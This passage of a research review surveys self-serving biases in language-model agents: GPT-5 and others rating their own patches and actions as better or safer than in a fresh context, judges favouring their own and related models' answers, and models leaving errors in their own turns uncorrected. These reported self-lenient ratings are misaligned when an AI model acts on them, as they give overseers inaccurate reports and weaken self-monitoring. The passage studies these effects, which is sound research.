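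The real agents did something similar. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed step 1 in 95% of its reports about missing records. An agent at the faulty step also saw the fault in the material it received, so it had reason to look for the cause in an earlier step.

Arslan checked this with a version in which one company ran all six steps, so no agent had another company to blame. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the fault was. At matching positions, it was nearly the same with one company as with three:

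- 97.7% and 97.6%
- 5.4% and 1.6%
- 16.4% and 17.3%

Arslan therefore rejected the explanation that agents were protecting their own companies. This doesn't rule out a small bias, but the large gaps in the first comparison are not evidence of one.

### Which biases and which models

The foraging game is the only one of these experiments in which agents divided responsibility for a result they had jointly produced, and its model was nearly two years old when the results appeared. None of the experiments tested a model released in 2026 for these biases:

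| Experiment | Bias tested | What the models judged | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Okada and colleagues | Self-serving asymmetry, with shares that can be added up | Results of their own joint choices | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Xiang and colleagues | None towards themselves | Other people's teamwork | Ten models from 2024 or earlier |
| Malberg and colleagues | Self-serving asymmetry | Tasks they were told they had done | 20 models from 2024 or earlier |
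| Li and colleagues | Actor-observer asymmetry | Failures in work they had not done | Models up to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025 |
| Arslan | Reluctance to blame one's own company | Faults in a chain they had worked in | GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025 |

These results also give little basis for guessing how newer models would behave. In the failures between agents, GPT-5.1 had a larger net asymmetry than its predecessor GPT-5, but Qwen3-4B, which is much smaller than the leading models, had the largest of all.

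## How models rate an action they have just taken

Most of the models in those experiments judged work they had not done, or saw their own moves listed in a table. Khullar and colleagues instead asked models to rate work they had just produced, such as code, and to rate the same work again in a new conversation. The ratings were usually more favourable when the conversation presented the work as the model's own, a pattern called self-attribution bias. These ratings measure quality rather than shares of credit, but an agent that overrates its own code may also claim too much credit for the program.

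### One patch in three conversations

A patch is a set of changes to a program's code. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the same patch in three formats:

| Format | Where the patch appears | When the model rates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same turn | In the model's answer | Later in the same answer |
| Previous turn | In the model's earlier answer | In its next answer, after a user asks for a rating |
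| Fresh context | In a user's message in a new conversation | In its first answer |

Khullar and colleagues also varied who had written the patch. In an on-policy test, a model rates text it has just generated. In an off-policy test, the text comes from elsewhere. For example, researchers may insert another model's patch into the conversation as if the rater had written it earlier. Developers often test judges off-policy because they can reuse one set of examples for every model. But a coding agent that reviews its own changes is working on-policy, so these tests can miss a bias that appears only when a model rates its own work.

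### Telling good patches from bad ones

The most informative experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Khullar and colleagues picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, to get plenty of wrong patches. Each model received a problem and the relevant code, wrote one patch, and rated the patch's correctness out of 10. The projects' test suites then showed whether the patch worked. The whole study covered ten models (the paper lists eleven names) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025.

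To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The results for patches written by GPT-5 were:

| Rater | Format | AUROC |
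| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Fresh context | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Previous turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | Same turn | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Previous turn | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Same turn | 0.99 |

The paper is not fully consistent about which model gave which ratings. This table follows the graph's caption, but one passage in the text seems to describe Claude Sonnet 4 as the only rater.

The GPT-5 rows give the cleanest comparison because only the format changes. Out of every 100 pairs of one working and one faulty patch, GPT-5 ranked about 1 wrongly when it rated the patches in a fresh context, 8 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 11 when it rated the patch in the same answer. So it could recognise its own faulty patches, but less reliably in the conversation where it had written them.

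GPT-5's ratings rose more for faulty patches, where accurate ratings would have been most useful, than for working ones. Adding two points to every rating would not have changed the order of the patches or the AUROC. The scale may explain part of the uneven increase, since a patch that already has a 9 can gain only one point.

In tests of security and risk, models also tended to rate their own actions as safer than they did in a fresh context.

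### When the bias appears

Writing a patch is not enough to make a model biased towards it. A reader of *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, asked whether models are kinder to their own work in general. Khullar replied with a comparison of every rater with every author, in which models showed very little leniency towards their own patches when they rated them in a fresh context.

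The bias was strongest when the rating model had written the patch and the conversation also presented it as the model's own. When another model had written the patch, placing it in the rating model's turn usually raised the rating much less, and sometimes not at all.

Off-policy results varied more for essays about ethical dilemmas. When the conversation presented the essays as the model's own, three of ten models rated them as less harmful and seven rated them as more harmful. The average shifts ranged from 0.74 points less harmful for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points more harmful for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

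The reader who had asked about leniency also noticed that most models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and wondered whether the ratings were very informative. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between the models that wrote the patches, but it is less of a problem for the comparison between formats, because GPT-5's ratings in a fresh context closely matched the test results.

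Merely telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before rating the risk of its code, and found no consistent change in the bias. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning, which they suggest may be because longer reasoning makes the interaction less on-policy.

### Comparison with active production

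The models' bias depends on having generated the work, as people's bias depends on actively producing it. But a model doesn't need to recall a patch that is still in its context window, and better recall wouldn't explain why the models became more generous mainly towards bad work.

It is also unclear what "having generated" the work means for a model. For the previous-turn format, Khullar and colleagues saved each model's patch and inserted it into the conversation as an earlier answer. A language model computes its internal state from the text it is given, so reading an exact copy of its own answer in the same place leaves it in nearly the same state as writing that answer did. The main difference is any hidden reasoning the software has since removed. For a person, writing an essay is a very different experience from reading it. The on-policy effect in models must instead come from something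 the model can detect in the text and its setting.

*From Simulation to Enaction* offers a possible mechanism. Five models each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same questions. Every model predicted the next word with more certainty when reading its own answers. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B without post-training showed no such difference.

The same research suggests that a model uses more than the words of an answer to judge whether it wrote them. When a user asks Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model usually chooses a food before it writes its first word. In one test, the researchers let it answer freely, then replaced its stored internal record of the question with the record of a request to describe haggis. The model then reported that someone else had written the start of its answer, apparently because it had compared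 the answer with a stored intention and found a mismatch.

This is closer to memory than rereading a patch is. But these experiments measured recognition, not ratings, so they don't show that recognising its own text makes a model more lenient. The recognition effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. If recognition causes self-attribution bias, small models should therefore have less of the bias. Khullar and colleagues found larger shifts in smaller models on simpler questions, but those tests were off-policy, where recognition should matter less.

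A model's belief about whether it did the work may also depend on how the work turned out. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some models claim authorship of successful coding runs more often than of failed ones.

### Standing by an earlier answer

Offering a patch as a solution implies that it works, so a model might rate the patch highly simply because a high rating is consistent with what it has already done. People have a similar tendency, called choice-supportive bias, to see an option as better once they have chosen it.

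Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested for this bias with questions such as which of two latitudes belongs to a given city. After a model answered, they sent it a second message that gave another model's supposed answer and accuracy, or withheld the answer. The first model could then change its answer. In half of the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead.

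Gemma 3 12B changed its earlier answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence well above what the evidence justified, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the bias. When they replaced the model's correct answers to an easy question with wrong ones, it changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying. The bias was also about as large when the cities were fictional and the conversation contained all their latitudes, so the model was not just favoring text in the conversation over knowledge from training.

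The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model. The model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This large effect from a statement about authorship seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' result. But Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author in a fresh context, where nothing else suggested that the patch was the model's own. Perhaps a statement can remove an impression of authorship more easily than it can create one. The tasks were also very different, so this is only a guess.

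Other experiments found that models favour what they have chosen, even when there is no correct answer. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), 19 models chose between two candidates and then interpreted neutral traits of each. All the models interpreted the rejected candidate's traits negatively on average, while most were positive or close to neutral about the chosen candidate's. The size of the bias varied widely between models, and some were less biased than a comparison group of 284 people. The bias also grew when the wording implied that the model controlled the choice. This suggests that the bias does not come only from knowing which candidate won, which might influence even an onlooker.

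Control also mattered in *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025). GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its opinion of him then shifted towards the essay's position. The shift was much larger when the researchers gave it the illusion of choosing which essay to write. The essay was in the model's context window either way, so its presence alone doesn't explain the difference.

Consistency fits the ratings of faulty patches well. But consistency alone would also lead a model to defend another model's patch that researchers had inserted into its turn, and models usually don't. Both explanations may apply, with a model defending an earlier answer only if it recognises the answer as its own.

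Asking a model for a patch with a deliberate mistake could show whether it overrates its patches because it generated them or because a high rating is consistent with having implied that they would work. If generating a patch raises the rating, the faulty patch should still score too high. If consistency raises it, there is no reason for the score to be inflated, because the model never implied that the faulty patch would work.

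### Errors that models leave uncorrected

Models also often fail to correct mistakes in their own turns. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and counted how often the model still reached the right result. Tsui defined the "blind spot" as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn ÷ success rate with it in the user's message).

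A model that succeeds 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message but only 28% of the time when it is in the model's own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%.

These models could often fix the error but didn't do so without a prompt. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to post-training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. This explanation doesn't involve pride or a preference for the model's own work.

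The models had not made the errors in the main test themselves, so Tsui claims only that an error's position in the conversation matters, not that its authorship does. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and may not have known enough to catch the rest.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement into models' reasoning, then asked the models to check that reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the statement elsewhere, for example in a user's message or in a block of text labelled as memory. Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out mistakes in arithmetic problems when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when they also appeared in the memory block. The best placement produced a statistically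 reliable improvement of 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the statement inside the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, its correction rate rose by only about 7 points, so repetition was not the main reason. General warnings that its reasoning might contain errors raised the rate to at most 23%, compared with 70% for the memory block.

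On arithmetic problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false statement about 83% of the time when the statement was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues argue that models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to single it out and reject it. The models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the mistake. However, the statement's position could also affect the answer.

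This explanation doesn't easily account for the ratings of patches. A request to rate a patch already draws attention to it, yet GPT-5 still judged its own patches less accurately in the conversation where it had written them. If only position mattered, other models' patches should have benefited just as much from appearing in GPT-5's turn. Failing to correct an error and rating faulty work too highly may therefore have different causes.

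It is less certain how the conversation affects ordinary reviews. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that a model found planted errors better when it reviewed its work in a new conversation than when it reviewed it a second time in the same one. However, reviewing in a new conversation was not reliably better than a single review of its own work.

### From one patch to a joint program

Each patch in Khullar and colleagues' study had one author, and no model divided credit with a partner. In a pipeline, an agent's own work appears in its earlier turns, while a partner's work usually arrives as a file, a tool result or a message. If the bias carries over to joint work, the agent would overrate its own part but not its partner's, and would claim too much credit if it based its share on those ratings. It might instead overrate the whole program, which would leave the shares unchanged.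 No experiment has tested which happens.

The tests were also short. An agent that works for hours alternates between writing its own text and reading large amounts of text from files and tools, and its software may replace older parts of the conversation with a summary. Khullar and colleagues did not test how such summaries affect the bias. If the summary leaves out the agent's patch and the agent later reads it from a file, the bias might shrink, because the patch would no longer appear as something the agent had just written.

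A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coder but starts a new conversation is in much the same position as GPT-5 in the fresh context, so self-attribution bias gives little reason to expect that reviewer to be lenient.

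## How models score their own answers and those of related models

A model might show self-preference by favouring code it has no record of writing, because it is the kind of code the model would have written. Researchers usually test for this in a new conversation without naming the author, so the judge is in the same position as another agent running on the author's model. These tests therefore also show whether agents favour their copies.

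### Why a raw gap misleads

The simplest measure is how often a judge prefers its own answer to a competitor's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with the names hidden. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. But the eight judges also ranked Opus's answers first on average and Qwen's last, so these figures mostly reflect how good the answers were.

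An answer key shows which comparisons a judge ought to win. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80% of comparisons, and the judge picks it in 95% of those and in 60% of the rest. It votes for itself

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

of the time, which is only 8 points too often. But it gave itself 12 points of votes it didn't deserve and withheld 4 points that it did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* therefore measures bias only in the comparisons that the judge should lose.

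### Recognition and familiarity

One of the two main explanations proposed for self-preference, both from 2024, is that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng put this forward in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by a person or another model. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. It also preferred them by a wider margin than people did. People chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%.

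Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate. The better a version of a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. In both tests the model chooses between two texts, so a style natural to the model could influence both answers.

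Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. They measured it by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token),

where a token is a word or part of a word. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that likes predictable text will favour its own work without recognising it.

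Wataoka and colleagues compared model judges' preferences with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. Four of the six judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most judges, the effect was about the same whether or not they had written the answer.

GPT-4 had the largest self-preference in the study, though it was not among those six because its probabilities were unavailable. Its judgment matched people's in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other one, a gap of 52 percentage points.

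A perfect judge could have nearly the same gap if people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and people choose the better answer 90% of the time. They prefer GPT-4's answer in 820 cases and are right in 810, so a perfect judge agrees with them 99% of the time. They prefer the other answer in 180 cases but are right in only 90, so a perfect judge agrees with them half the time. The gap is 49 points even though the judge has no bias. Wataoka and colleagues may still be right that GPT-4 favoured itself, but the size of the gap is poor evidence for it.

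### Models that grade one another

A judge's favouritism is easier to isolate when several judges grade the same answers. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each. Every model answered all 420 questions and scored every answer from 1 to 10, with names hidden and the order shuffled. This produced 55,440 scores, not counting those that models gave themselves. Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did on average, but for several the gap was close to zero or negative.

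This gap combines favouritism with a judge's leniency towards all models. The 12 judges differed markedly in strictness, and Margalit and colleagues caution that the gap does not separate the effects of strictness from those of self-recognition or a preference for a certain style.

They also ran the test on 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.538 for self-scores. Favouritism is only one possible reason for the lower correlation. Each peer score averages 11 judges, so much of the difference between strict and lenient judges cancels out. Each self-score comes from one judge, so it would probably track accuracy less well even if every judge were impartial. Comparing self-scores with the scores of one randomly chosen peer would be a fairer test.

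Peer scores were also less reliable for individual answers than for ranking models. One of the researchers rated 540 of the answers to the models' own questions, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the peers' average scores. Margalit and colleagues had only one person's ratings to compare, so some of the disagreement may be due to that rater.

Ansari and colleagues avoided the leniency problem by comparing ranks, since a judge can't rank every answer first. For each answer, they subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven judges gave it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed the bias.

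With eight answers, a model's average place for its own answer is 1 + 7 × (1 − its win rate). Adding the published bias gives the average place from the other judges:

| Model | Place from other judges | Place from itself | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
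| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Opus appears much less biased than the two GPT models, but its answers already ranked second on average, so they could rise by only about one place, and its bias was close to that maximum. The differences are therefore not a fair ranking of how much the models favour themselves.

A model can score its own answers lower than other judges do and still rank them higher. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them more than two places higher. It probably graded strictly in general, and even more strictly when grading its competitors.

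The bias was about the same, 1.26 places, when the judges had no list of criteria. It was roughly half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models ranked consultations with a simulated patient. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so on some questions a model may have been right to disagree with the other seven.

### Criteria that a program can check

Clear criteria might be expected to leave little room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a particular test. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and calculated

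share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone has a ratio of 1.

On instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically reliable. On code, most ratios were clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, and 20 for GPT-5.

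GPT-5 had a high ratio, but it was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A very accurate judge passes few faulty programs from other models, so the ratio's denominator is small and the ratio can be large even if the judge passes few of its own faulty programs. For example, a judge that passed 10% of its own faulty programs and 0.5% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20.

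The failures may also have differed in kind. GPT-5's own failures are mistakes it did not catch while writing the program, whereas a weaker model's failures probably include many that GPT-5 can easily detect. Even a judge with no favouritism would miss more of its own mistakes if it had the same blind spots when writing and judging. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they account for difficulty and judge quality, but shared blind spots probably explain part of the factor of 20.

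Results were mixed on medical conversations, where many criteria were subjective and the reference was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, meaning it graded its own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

### The case that most self-preference is uncertainty

A judge that guesses on hard questions can look biased, because it often picks its own wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reran four earlier experiments with a control for this.

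Whenever a judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, the researchers replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, then had the judge compare again. If a judge votes for its own worse answers 62% of the time and for other models' worse answers 43% of the time, only the difference of 19 percentage points counts as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the effects were no longer statistically significant. The results varied widely:

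| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Extra votes compared with other models' worse answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
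| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The 89.6% figure is the average reduction across 50 tests, which exclude the news summaries. When a judge favoured itself less than it favoured other models, its reduction counted as more than 100%, which partly offset the judges that remained biased. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The objection therefore still holds for most of the measured bias, but the average hides some judges that still substantially favoured themselves.

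The remaining self-preference is strongest in the larger Qwen and Llama models on exam questions. These models make few mistakes, so the samples are small, with only 50 questions for Qwen 2.5 72B. Some self-preference also remains on open-ended instructions, translation and questions about common misconceptions.

A judge might prefer its own wrong answer because it still calculates that the answer is right. The researchers checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so agreement with the answer doesn't seem to explain the remaining preference.

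The control especially weakens the early evidence for recognition. On both sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. However, this result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by selecting pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They then compared how often a model chose its own answer with a baseline that excluded that model's answers. Among 20 models, greater ability often didn't come with lower bias, and sometimes came with higher bias. Asking judges to compare specific qualities one at a time reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%, which fits the idea that judges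 rely more on general impressions when a comparison is hard.

Uncertainty also can't explain most of the bias in the medical rankings. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give each an average place of 4.5, which would improve the places of the weakest answers. Noise alone might therefore explain Qwen 3.8 27B's small bias. But it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers from slightly below the middle to near the top, or why Opus moved its own answers even further from the middle than the other judges had.

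### What labels do

If models favour their own work because they recognise it, telling them who wrote each answer should increase the bias. Ansari and colleagues tested this by attaching each model's name to its answers for 200 of the medical questions. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places without names to 1.15 with them. The average drop was statistically reliable, but Opus was the only model that showed a clear change.

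Labels had a much larger effect in the experiment with story elements, 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Chae and colleagues compared the labelled scores with each judge's earlier scores for unlabelled selections. On average across the ten judges, the label "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28. Roughly two-thirds of the effect therefore came from lower scores for work labelled as another model's.

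Six judges raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly showed only the increase, GPT-5.5 clearly showed only the decrease, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores with either label.

A second test used research proposals. The "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. Simple favouritism would not explain the lower feasibility score, so the label may instead have led the judges to expect a particular kind of proposal.

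The two studies may disagree because they used different labels. The label "GPT-5.6 Sol" can lead a judge to favour its own answer only if the judge recognises the name as its own, and the name's reputation could also affect the score. "Your own selection" is unambiguous. The medical judges also saw full answers in a recognisable style and strongly favoured their own before they saw any names, so labels had less bias to add. The selections of story elements, by contrast, contained no text written by the models.

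Earlier results were just as mixed. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the authors' names on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed their preference to the summary labeled with their own name for one set of news articles but not for the other. In Margalit and colleagues' experiment, showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

Labels matter for sibling agents because a pipeline usually presents a sibling's work as coming from another agent, even if both run on the same model. In the experiment with story elements, a judge's own selections averaged about 4.5 out of 7 when the label attributed them to another model, and about 4.9 when the label was correct. A judge could therefore give a sibling's work a lower score because of its label, even if the style of the work raises the score.

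### Models from the same family

Agents in a pipeline may also run on different models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from other models in their own family, using four families of open models and 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, and no judge assessed its own output.

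A judge may support its own family more than the others because that family gave better answers. Across the four families, the difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen, which gave the best answers, by 16 points, and the Yi judge did not favour Yi, which gave the worst.

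Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the family being judged the same and compared judges. The table shows how much of the vote each family received, with ties counting as half and differences calculated before rounding:

| Family | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
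| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The Yi judge rated Yi's answers slightly below average, but the other judges rated them much lower. The Yi judge's favouritism was as large as the Qwen judge's.

The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for people's opinions of the same answers, and they may have underestimated it. In 55% of comparisons, a judge chose a different winner when the answers swapped places. They counted these comparisons as ties, which hid any favouritism in them.

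Familiarity seems to explain much of the favouritism. Judges assigned answers from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61%.

That percentage is not the share of favouritism that familiarity causes. A judge may find good answers more predictable, and similar training data, for example, could make related models' answers both more predictable and more appealing. Awuni and colleagues suggest separating these possibilities by changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

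Judges also favoured related models in other experiments. Pombal and colleagues excluded the judge's own outputs when they calculated their ratio for related models, and the results were similar to those for self-preference. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this average includes each judge's own answers.

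The medical study's two averages make it possible to estimate how much of the favour went to relatives. Take the average place that an answer received from the six judges outside its family. Suppose its own model placed it *a* places higher than that, and the other model in the family placed it *b* places higher. The family average gives

(a + b) ÷ 2 = 1.27.

The relative is one of the seven "other judges" in the measure of self-preference, so its favour reduces that measure by a seventh of *b*:

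a − b ÷ 7 = 1.22.

If both averages weight every answer equally, *a* is about 1.4 and *b* about 1.2, so a related model's answer received more than four-fifths of the advantage that a model gave its own. This is an average over four pairs of models, and individual families may differ. Ansari and colleagues say that properly separating the two kinds of preference would take more models per family and repeated answers from each.

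### Playing against oneself

A model could also favour a copy of itself by cooperating with it more. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a game in which each player receives 10 points a round and chooses how many to put in a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to the contributor, so a player scores highest by keeping everything, whatever the other player does. But if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

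GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B, for 20 rounds a game. The instructions described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the player's own model name. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model's instructions gave the opponent its own name. In the first version, the models explained their reasoning and received a reminder of the opponent's name every round. The second version used different wording and left out both of these steps:

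| Model | Version 1, both told to help the group | Version 1, both told to maximise their own points | Version 2, both told to help the group | Version 2, both told to maximise their own points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

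In the first version, the models gave less when told to help the group and more when told to maximise their own points. If they simply favoured their copies, they should have given more in every case. Most of the effect disappeared in the second version.

Self-interest, rather than generosity, could explain why models with selfish instructions contributed more. A player that expects its copy to make the same choice should contribute everything, because each would then get 16 points instead of 10. Some models wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities, which fits this explanation. But they seldom discussed playing against themselves, so the explanation is uncertain.

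In a third version, four real copies of the same model played together. When told that it was playing copies of itself, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if asked to help the group, but its contributions did not clearly change if it was asked to maximise its own points. Llama 4 also contributed more if asked to help the group, but less if asked to maximise its own points. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly under any instructions. Telling a model that it is playing copies can therefore change how it plays, but Long and Teplica did not find a general tendency to help copies.

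### Self-credit or shared taste

In studies of graded text, at least some models favoured answers from copies of themselves and from related models. The medical judges favoured answers from their own model, even though they had no record of writing them and saw no names. Judges from all four model families that Awuni and colleagues tested favoured related models. The effect is probably smaller than the early measurements suggested, because few of them controlled for uncertainty.

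Shared taste explains this better than self-credit. If a model were crediting itself for its own work, its relatives should get much less of the benefit, and labeling answers with model names should increase the bias. In the medical study, relatives seem to have received most of the benefit, and the labels slightly reduced the bias. Models from one family often learn from similar data and training methods, so they may write similar answers and give high scores to the same qualities. People can show the same bias without vanity, as when an examiner prefers essays that argue the way the examiner would.

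The experiment with story elements is the best evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model had a recognisable taste, and about half the time a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection. Yet the models showed almost no self-preference when they rated unlabelled selections. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity, but every selection was drawn from the same ready-made sentences, so no judge had wording of its own to prefer. The result may mean that models' shared taste is more for how an answer is written than for which ideas it contains.

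Ross and Sicoly found that spouses overstated their own part in things they had done and could remember. A model judging an unlabelled answer has no record of having written it. The closer parallel in AI agents is models' leniency towards work from their own earlier turns, which depends on the conversation as well as the text of that work.

An agent's preference for its own model family's style would distort how it divides credit mainly in teams that mix families, because in a single-family team everyone's score would rise together. Suppose a planner, a coder and a reviewer did equally good work, but the reviewer comes from a different family. The planner gives itself and the coder 8 out of 10 and the reviewer 6. If it divided credit in proportion to those scores, the planner and coder would get 36% each and the reviewer 27%, instead of a third each. The planner would overclaim by only 3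 percentage points, but the reviewer would lose 6.

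## Rewarding agents by their own reports of credit

If an agent overrates its own work and those ratings set its rewards in reinforcement learning, training can make the overrated behaviour more common. Li, Tian and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied actor-observer asymmetry, tried such rewards on pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems. One agent, the Thinker, writes out reasoning. The other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer, which a verifier compares with the correct one.

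### What a shared reward hides

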